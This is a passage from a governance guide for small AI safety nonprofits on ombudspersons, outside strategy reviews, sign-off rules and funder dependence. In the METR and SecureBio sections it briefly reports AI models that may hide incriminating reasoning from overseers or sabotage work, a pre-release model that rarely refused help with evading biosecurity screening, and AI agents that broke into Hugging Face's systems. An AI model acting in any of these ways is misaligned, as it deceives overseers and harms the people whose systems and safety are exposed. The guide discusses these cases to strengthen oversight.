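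Telling an ombudsperson about a problem does not start any of these processes. Under the bar association's model law, she cannot receive legal notice of a claim on the group's behalf, so a board can truthfully say it knew nothing about a problem she has known about for months. A group that appoints an ombudsperson therefore also needs someone who can receive a formal complaint about the director, most obviously an external board member.

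### A complaint against the founder of group A

Suppose a junior researcher at group A runs four tests of a tool for catching misbehaving AI systems, and one fails. A's founder and director tells him to leave the failure out of the report to A's main funder. She says that the tool could save lives and that reporting the failure might lose them the grant. When he objects, she mentions that his contract ends in June.

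He calls A's ombudsperson, an outside contractor, from his own phone. Before he describes the problem, the ombudsperson explains the exceptions to confidentiality and tells him that the call is not a formal complaint, so any legal deadlines keep running. The American Bar Association recommends opening this way because it can create an implied contract between them. The ombudsperson also advises him to keep his own dated notes, since the ombudsperson will destroy any they take during the call.

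They go through his options. He could rehearse what to say and raise the matter with the founder again, make a formal complaint, see a lawyer or wait. The ombudsperson could also speak to the founder for him, or take a general concern to A's external board member. Because he is afraid for his job, he chooses the general concern. Only two people worked on the tests, so the ombudsperson warns him that the founder may guess who raised it, and reads him the exact wording before passing it on.

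The ombudsperson recommends only one thing to the external board member, checking grant reports against the underlying results before they go out. When the board member asks whether somebody has complained, the ombudsperson will neither confirm nor deny it, and does not mention the founder, the tool or the report. If the researcher had described a credible threat of violence, the ombudsperson could have warned the board or the police without his consent, but pressure to mislead a funder does not meet that test.

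The board member moves A's integrity audit to an earlier date and adds grant reports to the claims it will check. The examiner asks for every run of the tests and finds the missing one. The board can now correct the report using evidence that did not come from the researcher.

The founder guesses anyway, and ten days later she tells the researcher that she won't renew his contract. He sends a formal complaint to the external board member, which puts the board on notice and requires it to act. The board excludes the founder and pays an outside investigator $9,000 for 30 hours of work. The ombudsperson can still advise the researcher privately, but gives the investigator no notes or testimony. The investigator finds that the founder ordered the omission, but cannot establish why the founder dropped the contract, because an email from January shows that the founder was already thinking of cutting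 the post.

The board could dismiss the founder, but it gives her a written warning, takes the decision about the contract away from her and extends the contract by a year. The researcher leaves in the autumn anyway, because he still has to share an office with her. The ombudsperson helped him get the report corrected and gave him time to think before he complained formally, but could not protect him from a founder who could narrow the suspects down to two.

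### What happened at Effective Ventures

Effective altruism has had a shared service for such concerns since 2015. The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism listens to people who have had bad experiences in the movement and advises them. Unlike an ombudsperson, the team also acts against people. Its tasks include banning people from the Centre's events and warning other organisations about them, according to the Centre's *What does “community health” mean?*

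In 2021 the team heard about the conduct of a man who had joined the board of Effective Ventures' British charity the year before. The incident happened before he became a trustee. The Centre was then a project of Effective Ventures, so the team worked for an organisation that he helped to govern. The full board did not learn that the report concerned him until February 2023, after TIME magazine had described the incident without naming him. He resigned on 11 February, and the other trustees, including Zabel and Beckstead, announced that an independent law firm would examine his behaviour and the team's response.

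On 12 February the trustees filed a second serious incident report with the Charity Commission; the first was about the collapse of FTX. English charities must immediately report serious incidents, including alleged harm to anyone who comes into contact with the charity through its work. The Commission noted that the trustees had investigated on their own initiative. It judged their revised safeguarding policies broadly in line with its guidance, but advised the trustees to strengthen them.

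The law firm interviewed the former trustee, members of the team and several women, and read messages from the time. In 2024 the boards of Effective Ventures published their conclusions, agreeing that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger and less influential women and that his actions had caused substantial harm. They banned him from their activities for two years from the date of his resignation. The Charity Commission's report uses milder language, calling the matter an isolated serious incident, but it was describing the charity's own exposure, while the boards looked at his conduct across a wider community.

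The boards also concluded that the team had made "important mistakes", though not intentionally, and had handled some of the reports about him reasonably. The caseworker was a friend of his, and no rule required her to pass the case to a colleague. The boards had no clear evidence that the friendship biased her, but thought it undermined the credibility of her work. Some of the similar incidents happened after she had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate. The team had no policy on when to alert the board. Few people checked the caseworker's decisions, and her manager had only part of the information. One board member had also heard part of the story, but as an employee of a research institute.

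Only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report, and the boards withheld some of their evidence to protect the women's anonymity. Readers therefore have to trust an organisation's account of its own former trustee and staff, though the account is more believable because it criticises both.

Anyone who helps people with complaints about her own employer has duties that can conflict, because complainants may need her to keep quiet while her employer may need to know about a trustee who could harm others. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024) warned that the team might have to tell Effective Ventures about serious misconduct by anyone connected with the charity, and that Effective Ventures might then discipline that person against the complainant's wishes or inform the Charity Commission. People unsure whether someone worked for the charity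 could first email an assistant a list of names, including decoys if they liked, to find out. While the law firm was still investigating, the Centre for Effective Altruism said the team was considering leaving its parent organisations.

An outside ombudsperson would not have been employed by the trustee's charity, but she might not have told the board any sooner, because she too would have needed the complainant's consent or a way to protect the complainant's identity. She also could not have banned anyone. The larger problem was the lack of a rule for escalating complaints. A group can have its ombudsperson respond to any serious complaint about a director or board member by asking the complainant for permission to tell one external board member that the complaint exists. If the complainant refuses, the ombudsperson can ask again when somebody else complains about the same person.

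### Three arrangements and their cost

Group A could hire a part-time contractor, share an ombudsperson with other groups, or name an external board member as the contact. For planning, the fees below assume $250 an hour, or $2,000 for an eight-hour day, and 12 hours of work per case, but a group should get its own quotes.

An ombudsperson for a small group will have few cases. Resologics' *The Difference Between HR and Organizational Ombuds Functions*, a post from a firm that sells the service, says that an ombudsperson sees 3% to 5% of an organisation's members each year. At that rate, A would have one case every three to six years. The true rate in a group of six could be quite different.

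| Arrangement | Yearly cost to A | Likely cases | Threat to anonymity in a staff of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time contractor | About $4,900 | One every three to six years | Medium: an extra invoice or a report on A alone can reveal that somebody called |
| Service shared by ten groups | About $3,000 | Three to six a year across all ten | Lowest, if reports combine the groups |
| External board member | No fee, but 12 hours a case | One every three to six years | Highest: the member knows the staff and may have to tell the board |

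The contractor's price, 0.5% of A's spending, covers 16 hours a year for introductions, check-ins and a short report, plus an average of nearly four hours for cases. A should pay a flat fee, because the director could infer from an extra $3,000 bill in October that somebody had complained in September.

An American charity of A's size may pay less or nothing. MWI, a dispute resolution firm, offers free or discounted service to charities with fewer than 200 employees if they promote it to all staff and their director or board president signs its charter (*Ombuds Public Service Initiatives*). It normally gives staff a choice of at least two ombudspeople (*Outsourced Organizational Ombuds Team*). Groups outside the US can search the International Ombuds Association's directory (*Welcome to the Outsourced Ombuds and Consultant Directory*), but the association does not verify anyone's qualifications,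 so they need to check references themselves.

The ten groups that pool their audits could also share an ombudsperson. They have 116 staff between them, so the job would take about 20 days a year and cost about $40,000. If the groups split half the bill equally and half by headcount, A pays about $3,000, B $4,600 and C $8,000, and each pays less than it would for its own contractor. The ombudsperson would also get regular practice, and she could protect a complainant at A by sending the same recommendation to all ten boards.

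The International Ombuds Association runs something similar for its own members, who work at many different organisations. Its executive director, Miller (2026), reports in *Organizational Ombuds, The Secret Sauce For Any Association* that after three years most of the service's users come about problems at their own workplaces. This suggests that people will take workplace problems to an ombudsperson their employer did not hire, though the association's members are mostly ombudspeople and need less persuading than most. In AI safety, a shared ombudsperson will sometimes know both parties, or hear from both sides of a dispute between two groups, so the pool needs a second person to take those cases.

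An external board member costs nothing, but a single case would take half of the 24 hours a year that such a member typically gives. He also isn't an ombudsperson by the association's standards, because he helps make policy and would vote on the founder's dismissal. He can't promise to keep a serious complaint to himself, since he owes a duty to the charity. Unlike an ombudsperson, he can put the complaint on the agenda and order an investigation. A should name him as the formal channel whatever else it buys. If it buys nothing else, it should call him a complaints contact and tell staff that he may have to act on what he hears.

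### Do ombuds offices change behaviour?

Nobody has shown that ombudspersons work. The best data concern formal procedures, the alternative that most employers use. In *Why Sexual Harassment Programs Backfire*, Dobbin and Kalev (2020) followed more than 800 American companies from the 1970s to the early 2000s and found that the number of women in management declined after companies introduced formal harassment grievance procedures. At the companies that started with the fewest female managers, the number of African American women in management fell by 14% over several years, and the numbers of Latina and Asian American women fell by 10% each. Dobbin and Kalev attribute the decline to retaliation against people who complain. However, they measured how many women stayed and were promoted, which is only an indirect measure of harassment.

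Their case for ombuds offices rests on examples. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened one in 1973, and by the early 1980s it was receiving 500 complaints a year. More than 90% of the people who used it wanted an informal, confidential process, and 75% feared that a formal complaint would bring reprisals. At the University of Pennsylvania, complaints and resolutions jumped once the university announced that victims of harassment could use its ombuds office. These figures show demand for the service but not that anyone behaved better because of it, and both universities have thousands of staff. In a separate paper, Dobbin and Kalev call for more research on ombuds offices and add that any complaint system depends on the attitude of the organisation's leaders, which is a problem when the complaint is about a leader.

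The ombuds profession's own figures are of little use here. *The Modern Ombuds* (2020), a promotional brochure from the International Ombuds Association, puts the savings at $22 for every dollar spent. Even if that were accurate for large employers, it would only be a claim about costs.

A small group can reasonably pay $3,000 to give frightened staff somewhere to get advice, but it has much less reason to expect this to change the founder's behavior.

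### Signs that it has failed

Two years without a case is weak evidence of a problem at group A, though it would be worrying at a large employer. If each employee has a 3% to 5% chance of using the service in a year, A has a 54% to 69% chance of seeing no cases in two years even if the service works well. At group C, with 35 staff, the chance is only 3% to 12%, so having no cases there should prompt a check of the service. For the ten groups together, the chance is below 0.1%. A can learn more by having the shared service survey staff at all ten groups anonymously about whether they know how to reach the ombudsperson and whether they would.

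The board should also worry if it first hears of a serious problem from a journalist or a resignation letter, if the ombudsperson also coaches the director for a fee, or if the director asks who has been calling. The rule against permanent records can also cause a less visible failure. If A changes contractor every two years, three people could complain about the same founder over six years, and each ombudsperson would think it was the first complaint. Dobbin and Kalev describe a partial remedy, a service called Callisto that stores a person's dated complaint and can notify them if somebody else reports the same individual. A pool of groups might find Callisto more useful than A would alone.

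The earliest warning sign is a contract that the director can end at will, which weakens an ombudsperson for the same reason it weakens an auditor. Under the faculty ombuds charter at Wichita State University (2024), nobody who may be the subject of a complaint should be able to retaliate by abolishing the post or cutting its budget. Group A can get the same protection by signing a two-year contract, paying each year's fee in advance and letting only the external board members end the contract early.

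## Having outsiders review strategy and the means used to pursue it

In a strategy review, outsiders examine the organization's plan even if no one on staff has raised a concern. Staff call an ombudsperson when something troubles them, but everyone in a high-conviction group may be content with a plan that an outsider would find useless or reckless.

### Sound, effective and acceptable

Reviewers can ask whether the work is technically sound, whether the plan would achieve its aim, and whether the means are acceptable even if the plan would work. The answers often differ. A group might run technically sound experiments on a safety technique that no AI company has any reason to adopt. Another might get a good law passed by forging a leaked memo from an AI company.

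The questions also require different knowledge. A machine learning researcher can check the experiments, and a former legislative aide knows why bills fail, but neither skill helps anyone decide whether it is fair to deceive voters. If the reviewers give only an overall verdict, such as "a strong team with a promising strategy", readers can't tell whether anyone considered the forged memo. The reviewers should therefore answer each question separately.

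Outside review of means matters most when members believe that catastrophe is near. The threat of extinction already makes ordinary harms look small, and a short deadline also removes the fear of being found out, which helps keep most organisations fairly honest. A group that expects a catastrophe within three years, and expects a lie to stay hidden for five, has no reason to consider the damage to its reputation.

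A reviewer who shares the group's beliefs about the risk may check its reasoning, find no mistake and approve the lie. A reviewer who thinks the risk is remote will see little benefit to justify the deception and will probably object. That reviewer may be a poor judge of whether the plan would prevent a catastrophe, but can speak for the many people who don't share the group's beliefs and would be deceived anyway.

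Sceptics can be wrong about the means a group should use. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* quotes a dispute over whether alarming rhetoric about AI leads to violence. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued that the rhetoric of the movement's fringe had always had the potential to cause violence. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that speech on important matters should not depend on what a madman might do. If an advocacy group asked both men to review its slogans, it would get opposite advice and its board would still have to decide, but the board would have heard the objection before the group printed them.

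### Running the review

1. The group writes a statement of four to six pages. It sets out the aim, how each main activity should help to achieve it, and which means the group would refuse to use. Each important assumption gets a rough probability and a condition for giving it up, for example: "We think there is a 40% chance that the state passes a testing law by 2028, and we will stop if no committee holds a hearing by next June."
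2. The external board members choose two or three reviewers, at least one of whom rejects the group's main premise. For most AI safety groups, that means someone who doubts that AI could cause human extinction. Staff can suggest the critic whose arguments they find hardest to answer, because they will ignore one they don't respect. Reviewers declare their conflicts and receive the same fee whatever they conclude, ideally from a pool like the one for audits.
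3. The reviewers read the internal version of the statement, the budget and recent board papers. They can talk to any employee without the director, and should ask several what they consider the weakest part of the plan.
4. Each reviewer writes a verdict alone. They then meet, discuss their differences and revise. The group may correct factual errors but not conclusions, and if the reviewers still disagree, the final document gives both views.
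5. The board replies in writing within 30 days. It accepts, rejects or postpones each recommendation, gives its reasons, and names a person and a date for anything it has agreed to do.
6. The group publishes the verdict and the reply together. It marks each redaction where it occurs and gives the reason for it.

Three reviewers working 20 hours each at $200 an hour would cost group B $12,000, or 0.3% of its annual spending. Group A could hire two reviewers for ten hours each at the same rate for $4,000, or 0.4% of its annual spending. A review every two years is probably enough, unless the group changes its aim.

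A director can undermine this check by steering the board towards reviewers who already admire the group, or towards a sceptic who knows too little to challenge its strategy. The board can also make the review useless by accepting every recommendation without setting dates for acting on them. There seems to be no study of whether strategy reviews improve the decisions of small nonprofits, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on a few examples from larger organisations.

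### Acts that need outside sign-off

A review every two years won't help with a stunt planned for Thursday. The group therefore also needs a short list of acts that staff may not carry out until someone outside the staff has agreed in writing:

- deceiving the public, officials or a company, including by using a false identity or making a claim that staff believe is exaggerated
- breaking the law, even peacefully
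- hiding who funds a campaign, a report or an allied group
- recording people secretly, or using information they gave in confidence
- approaching opponents at home or through their families
- experimenting on people without their knowledge, for instance by testing AI-written arguments on an online forum
- publishing details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system

An external board member and an outsider who rejects the group's main premise should both sign. They have three working days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. If either refuses, the full board can overrule the refusal only if most of its external members agree, and it must record its reasons.

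Approval does not make an illegal act legal. A charity that plans to break the law can lose its tax status, and whoever approved the plan can be prosecuted, so an organization considering such an act should first consult a lawyer, who will usually say no. A protest group that considers peaceful trespass its main tool will find this hard to accept. It can at least agree on general rules with a lawyer and an outsider, such as no threats and no participants under 18, and review any departure from them as a new act.

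The list works only if staff recognise when something they are doing is on it. A press officer who presents a weak result as a frightening one rarely thinks of it as deceiving the public. The examiner in an integrity audit can look for such cases by picking ten past press releases or campaign actions at random and checking whether any needed a signature.

### Group B's campaign

Group B wants a state law requiring outside tests before a company releases a powerful AI model, and it has set aside $500,000 for a year's campaign. It plans to publish a study showing that chatbots help people write convincing scam emails, and to lobby eleven undecided legislators. It will also spend $120,000 to launch an organisation called Parents for Safe AI. The members are real parents, but the organisation's website will not mention B, because some legislators have begun to dismiss B as a doomsday group.

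The plan goes to the external board members because hiding a funder is on the list. They move the strategy review earlier and choose a security researcher, a former aide to a state legislator, and an economist who thinks extinction by AI is science fiction to conduct it.

The security researcher finds the study careful but too narrow to support its headline. B tested the models through the API, which lacks some of the filters in the apps that families use. Two more weeks of testing would show whether the result holds in those apps. The aide points out that a bill gets no vote unless the committee's chair schedules one, and this chair blocked a similar bill last year. Even if B won over all eleven undecided legislators, the bill might never get a vote.

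The reviewers disagree about the parents' group. The director tells them that AI companies pay for organisations with equally innocent names, and that better odds of passing the law are worth more than a line on a website. The economist says that as a voter he would feel cheated. The aide was willing to accept the group at first, but changes her mind because a newspaper could reveal the funding mid-session. The security researcher still considers it acceptable. The reviewers record the disagreement in their document, and the economist, who is also B's outside signatory, refuses to sign.

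The board replies after 21 days. It orders the extra tests, moves most of the lobbying budget to the chair's district and puts B's name on the parents' website. It rejects the economist's advice to stop talking about extinction, because that is the reason B exists, and says so in its published reply.

Openness has a drawback, because two of the five parents' associations that had agreed to join withdraw when they see B's name. The bill dies in committee the next spring. The director is sure that secrecy would have saved it, but nobody can tell whether that is true.

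### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best-documented outside reviews in the field concern Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its models. In the first report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acting on its own would do something that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed and explains in unusual detail how METR reached its view.

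The official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft that showed the passages it planned to redact. Anthropic also shared a critique by its own staff. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for instance that the company had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

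METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication METR had interviewed only one person, who gave no sign of a serious inconsistency. One interview is a weak test, but a small group can easily copy the method and interview more people.

The follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of the text its overseers read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The questions were useful even without any suspicion that Anthropic was lying, because they made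 the company recheck something it had believed.

For each major claim, METR rated whether Anthropic had given enough information and whether the reasoning supported the claim, then said whether it agreed. It classed issues as minor, significant or critical by how much they affected the main conclusion. The final version of the review lists nine minor and three significant issues, down from 17 and six in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic fixed some of them before publishing its report.

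In 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version, and a companion covers a 3 March revision. METR recommends that readers use the review of the earlier version. It agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident in that conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

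Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of how people were using the model. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

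METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. A reviewer who already believes a conclusion can easily accept a bad argument for it, so a small group should ask its reviewers both whether they agree with the conclusion and whether the statement they read supports it well.

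METR reviewed an argument that Anthropic had written rather than building its own, and it was not asked whether a company worried about catastrophe should be building these models at all. Its reviews are therefore a good example of how to check technical soundness, but they offer little guidance on how to judge the means used to pursue a strategy.

| What METR and Anthropic did | What a small group can do |
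|---|---|
| METR read the unredacted draft and an internal critique | Give reviewers the internal strategy and any memo in which an employee argued against it |
| Anthropic answered a checklist of assumptions | Have the director sign a page of statements, such as "No funder has asked us to change a finding" |
| METR sought private interviews with staff | Let reviewers pick three employees for 30-minute calls |
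| METR graded issues by their effect on the conclusion | Use the same three grades |
| METR published reviews of the original and revised versions | Publish the verdict on the first draft, even if the group has since fixed it |

The signed page takes almost no money or effort, and if a statement on it turns out to be false, the board has a clear reason to discipline the director.

Anthropic has not made outside review a firm obligation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking it. He notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, could request an external review but had not done so when the company published a risk report in August 2026. A small group can avoid leaving review optional by putting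 the date of the next one in its bylaws.

### Contests, funders' reviews and ethics boards

Several cheaper or more familiar arrangements cover part of the same ground. The costs below are planning estimates for group B.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost to B | What the critics see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy review every two years | $6,000 | Internal papers and staff | The board can ignore it |
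| Criticism contest | $5,000 in prizes, plus judging | Public material | The group may reward mild criticism |
| Funder's commissioned review | Staff time | Whatever the funder requests | The funder sets the questions |
| Ethics board of three | $45,000 | Whatever the group shows it | Its only real threat may be to resign |

A group can hold a criticism contest, offering prizes for the best arguments against its work. This can attract people the board would not have thought to ask, including some whose anger has led them to study the group closely. In 2022, effective altruists offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. The contest closed about two months before FTX collapsed. Entrants could not see the accounts of Effective Ventures, so they could not have discovered that some projects were spending money that had not yet arrived. A contest works better for testing public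 claims than for checking private finances. An external board member should judge it, because staff will be tempted to choose a critic who proposes a small improvement.

Publishing the strategy may attract free criticism from outsiders. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, written by an outside reader of Anthropic's report, urges others in AI safety to make a habit of checking arguments like the report's. But few people will volunteer to read the strategy of a group with six staff.

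A funder's review is harder to ignore. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had its technical advisers and outside academics assess papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It reported strong reservations about the research but gave the institute $500,000. The next year it awarded $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside expert thought very highly of a newer paper. The reviewers looked mainly at the quality and relevance of the research, as one would expect for a research grant. A funder is also badly placed to question means it has paid for, and the grantee's staff will hesitate to tell it their doubts.

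A standing ethics board can learn about an organisation over several years and respond to decisions as they come up. Companies have had mixed results with them. Google closed its external AI advisory council in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of protests over two members. At Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, nine of the board's eleven members resigned in June 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations led Axon to put the project on hold, but members can apply that pressure only once.

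Some outside bodies have more power. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta funds it several years in advance through a trust. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that gives it a legal right to elect directors.

Axon paid each ethics board member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two official meetings. Three members on those terms would cost $45,000 a year, which is 4.5% of group A's spending, 1.1% of B's and 0.3% of C's. A small nonprofit with external board members has little reason to add a second, weaker board. An ethics board makes more sense for a for-profit lab whose investors control the board of directors, provided the lab's charter lets the ethics board block the acts on the sign-off list.

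### Can an AI model replace a reviewer?

A model could read group A's strategy in a minute for less than a dollar. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models judge AI safety research proposals the way experienced researchers do. They had Claude write 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

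The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one and scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers scored the preferred proposal higher about 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time when set to reason at length and 48% when set to reason briefly. The other models did little or no better than chance, including some that were among the best at other work. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little, though none came close to 77%.

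Baig and colleagues also found that the models made mistakes that matter for a strategy review. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. A group that asks a model "Will this plan get our bill passed?" may therefore get a careful answer that doesn't address whether the bill is worth passing.

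The human scores have limits too. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. All ten researchers also came from two AI safety programmes, so the test measures agreement with insiders, not how well a model could stand in for a sceptic.

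AI models seem to do better once somebody has chosen the question. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design experiments, the best model beat the human experts. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political economy, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A small group can reasonably use a model to check its statistics, list unstated assumptions and draft the best case against its plan. It should not count the model as one of its reviewers, especially since the model will often come from a company that the group judges.

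TASTE also reports that, before their discussions, researchers in different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement was 49% across all judgements but 68% among strongly confident ones. Discussion alone evidently did not produce agreement. A board should therefore hire more than one reviewer, have them write separately before they meet, and ask how confident they are in each conclusion. It can then give little weight to a recommendation that one reviewer makes with low confidence.

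### Knowledge, secrecy and speed

Staff often object that outsiders don't know enough, which is partly right for technical work, where a reviewer needs to understand the methods. But lack of knowledge explains only some disagreements. When Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions, they traced 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. A briefing and a round of factual corrections can fix many of these. Another 44% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI would behave, or from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Those disagreements arose among experts, so insiders can't dismiss them as ignorance. Staff also have no special expertise in judging whether a means is acceptable.

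Some plans need secrecy, for example because they name legislators a group hopes to persuade or describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed. Reviewers can still read everything under a confidentiality agreement, while the public gets a redacted version. When METR reviewed the pilot report, it assessed how much Anthropic had redacted and whether the stated reasons were good. It also assessed whether the redactions were fairly balanced against the public's interest, and whether they hid anything that mattered to METR's disagreements with Anthropic. Small groups can copy a sentence from the top of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI companies. The report states there that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

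If early publication would ruin a campaign, the board can postpone publication until after the vote, as long as it sets the publication date in advance. But a plan that would fail if the public ever learned of it almost certainly involves something on the sign-off list.

The objection about speed has some force, since METR's pilot review took ten weeks. Outside work can go much faster when the question is narrow. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its final report on 13 November. It found that an early version, with some outside filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to stop misuse of biology. OpenAI then supplied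 a version that refused every such request in the test, and released the model on 17 November. Judging a strategy takes longer than a technical test by specialists like this one.

Most of the group's work can continue during a review. Group B can keep running its study while the reviewers read, and needs to delay only the steps it could not undo, such as launching the parents' website. Even if the group stopped all work on a two-year plan for six weeks, it would lose about 6% of its time. Group B would have lost far more by spending the year on eleven legislators who had no power to bring the bill to a vote.

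## Limiting dependence on funders and AI companies

A board can agree with every criticism in a strategy review and still be unable to act on it, because funding for the programme the reviewers want to end pays half the salaries. A research group can be just as constrained by an AI company that lets it test unreleased models and could withdraw access at short notice. Neither the funder nor the company has to threaten anything, because staff know where the money and access come from and can guess which findings would be unwelcome. A small group can rarely end such dependence, but it can measure it and make the loss of any one supporter easier to survive.

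### Adding up one funder's share

Suppose a large foundation directly provides 45% of group B's income. Another 25% comes from a regranter, a fund that passes on money from other donors. B's annual report lists the foundation and the regranter as two funders, but the foundation also provides 80% of the regranter's money. The foundation therefore indirectly provides another 20% of B's income (80% of 25%), which brings its total share to 65%.

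The same calculation works for any number of regranters. For each one, B multiplies the regranter's share of B's income by the foundation's share of the regranter's money, then adds the results to the share of B's income that comes directly from the foundation. The figures are often in published accounts, and B can ask for them if they aren't. If the regranter won't answer, B should assume that all of the regranter's money comes from the foundation, which would bring the total to 70%.

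B also has $1.5 million in unrestricted reserves. If the foundation stops giving by both routes, B loses $2.6 million a year, or about $217,000 a month. Its reserves would cover that loss for just under seven months, provided the other donors keep giving and B doesn't cut its spending.

| What stops | Yearly loss | How long $1.5 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The direct grant only (45%) | $1.8 million | 10 months |
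| All of the foundation's money (65%) | $2.6 million | About 7 months |
| The direct grant and everything from the regranter (70%) | $2.8 million | About 6½ months |
| All income | $4 million | 4½ months |

A treasurer who counted only the direct grant would expect to have ten months. Even seven months is an optimistic deadline for finding new money, because B must keep enough to pay for closing. If notice pay, the lease and the final accounts would cost $400,000, the board has about five months before it must start closing. Money that a donor gave for a particular project doesn't count as reserves, since B can't spend it on anything else.

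The table also assumes that the other donors are unaffected. But small donors often follow a large one, and donors who own shares in the same AI company lose money at the same time. B should calculate how much of its income comes from people and foundations with large stakes in AI companies. If the foundation's donors own such shares and employees of AI companies give B another 10% of its income, the figure is 75%. B wouldn't lose all of that income if share prices fell, because the donors have other wealth, but none of them would be well placed to make up for the others.

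The count should also include non-cash support. If B receives free use of AI models that would cost $300,000 at list price, that is about 7% of its total resources of $4.3 million. Access to unreleased models or internal documents has no list price, so B can instead count the projects that depend on it. If five of the eight reports B plans this year need a company's cooperation, B should know what the researchers working on them would do if that cooperation ended.

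### Where the field's money comes from

Coefficient Giving is the field's main funder, and Gyges points out that its primary donors are investors in Anthropic. Anthropic's May 2021 announcement of its first large funding round named Dustin Moskovitz among the investors. Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, led the round, and Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of the grantmaker Schmidt Sciences, also invested. The announcement isn't evidence of what any of them owns today. Still, a safety group with grants from all three sources has less varied funding than its list of donors suggests.

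Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That is a good answer to the suspicion that a donor is trying to get richer, but grants are still linked to share prices, because a charity that owns Anthropic shares can give more away when they rise.

Coefficient Giving has already funded work that AI companies rely on. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. It runs on a $36 million grant and has Coefficient Giving as a funder, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Donors who had invested in Anthropic were thus helping to support an investigator of Anthropic's closest rival. OpenAI chose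 Redwood, and nothing suggests that the grant affected the findings. The funding would be a greater concern if Redwood investigated an incident at Anthropic.

Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told the news site Semafor that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan notes that this projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic did so in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a similar estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who puts the amount at $37 billion a year or more. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

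These sums are for all causes, and donors may prefer global health or animal welfare. But if only 1% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would gain $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving had granted it in total by 2023. A small group shouldn't hire in anticipation of this money, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and nobody knows what the shares will be worth then.

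Stan worries most that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on how highly investors value them. The incentive is weak for any single report, since a group of six people is unlikely to move the price of a $1.5 trillion company. The greater danger is that many donors will cut their grants at once. A serious AI accident could cause that, and investigators would then lose funding when people most needed them.

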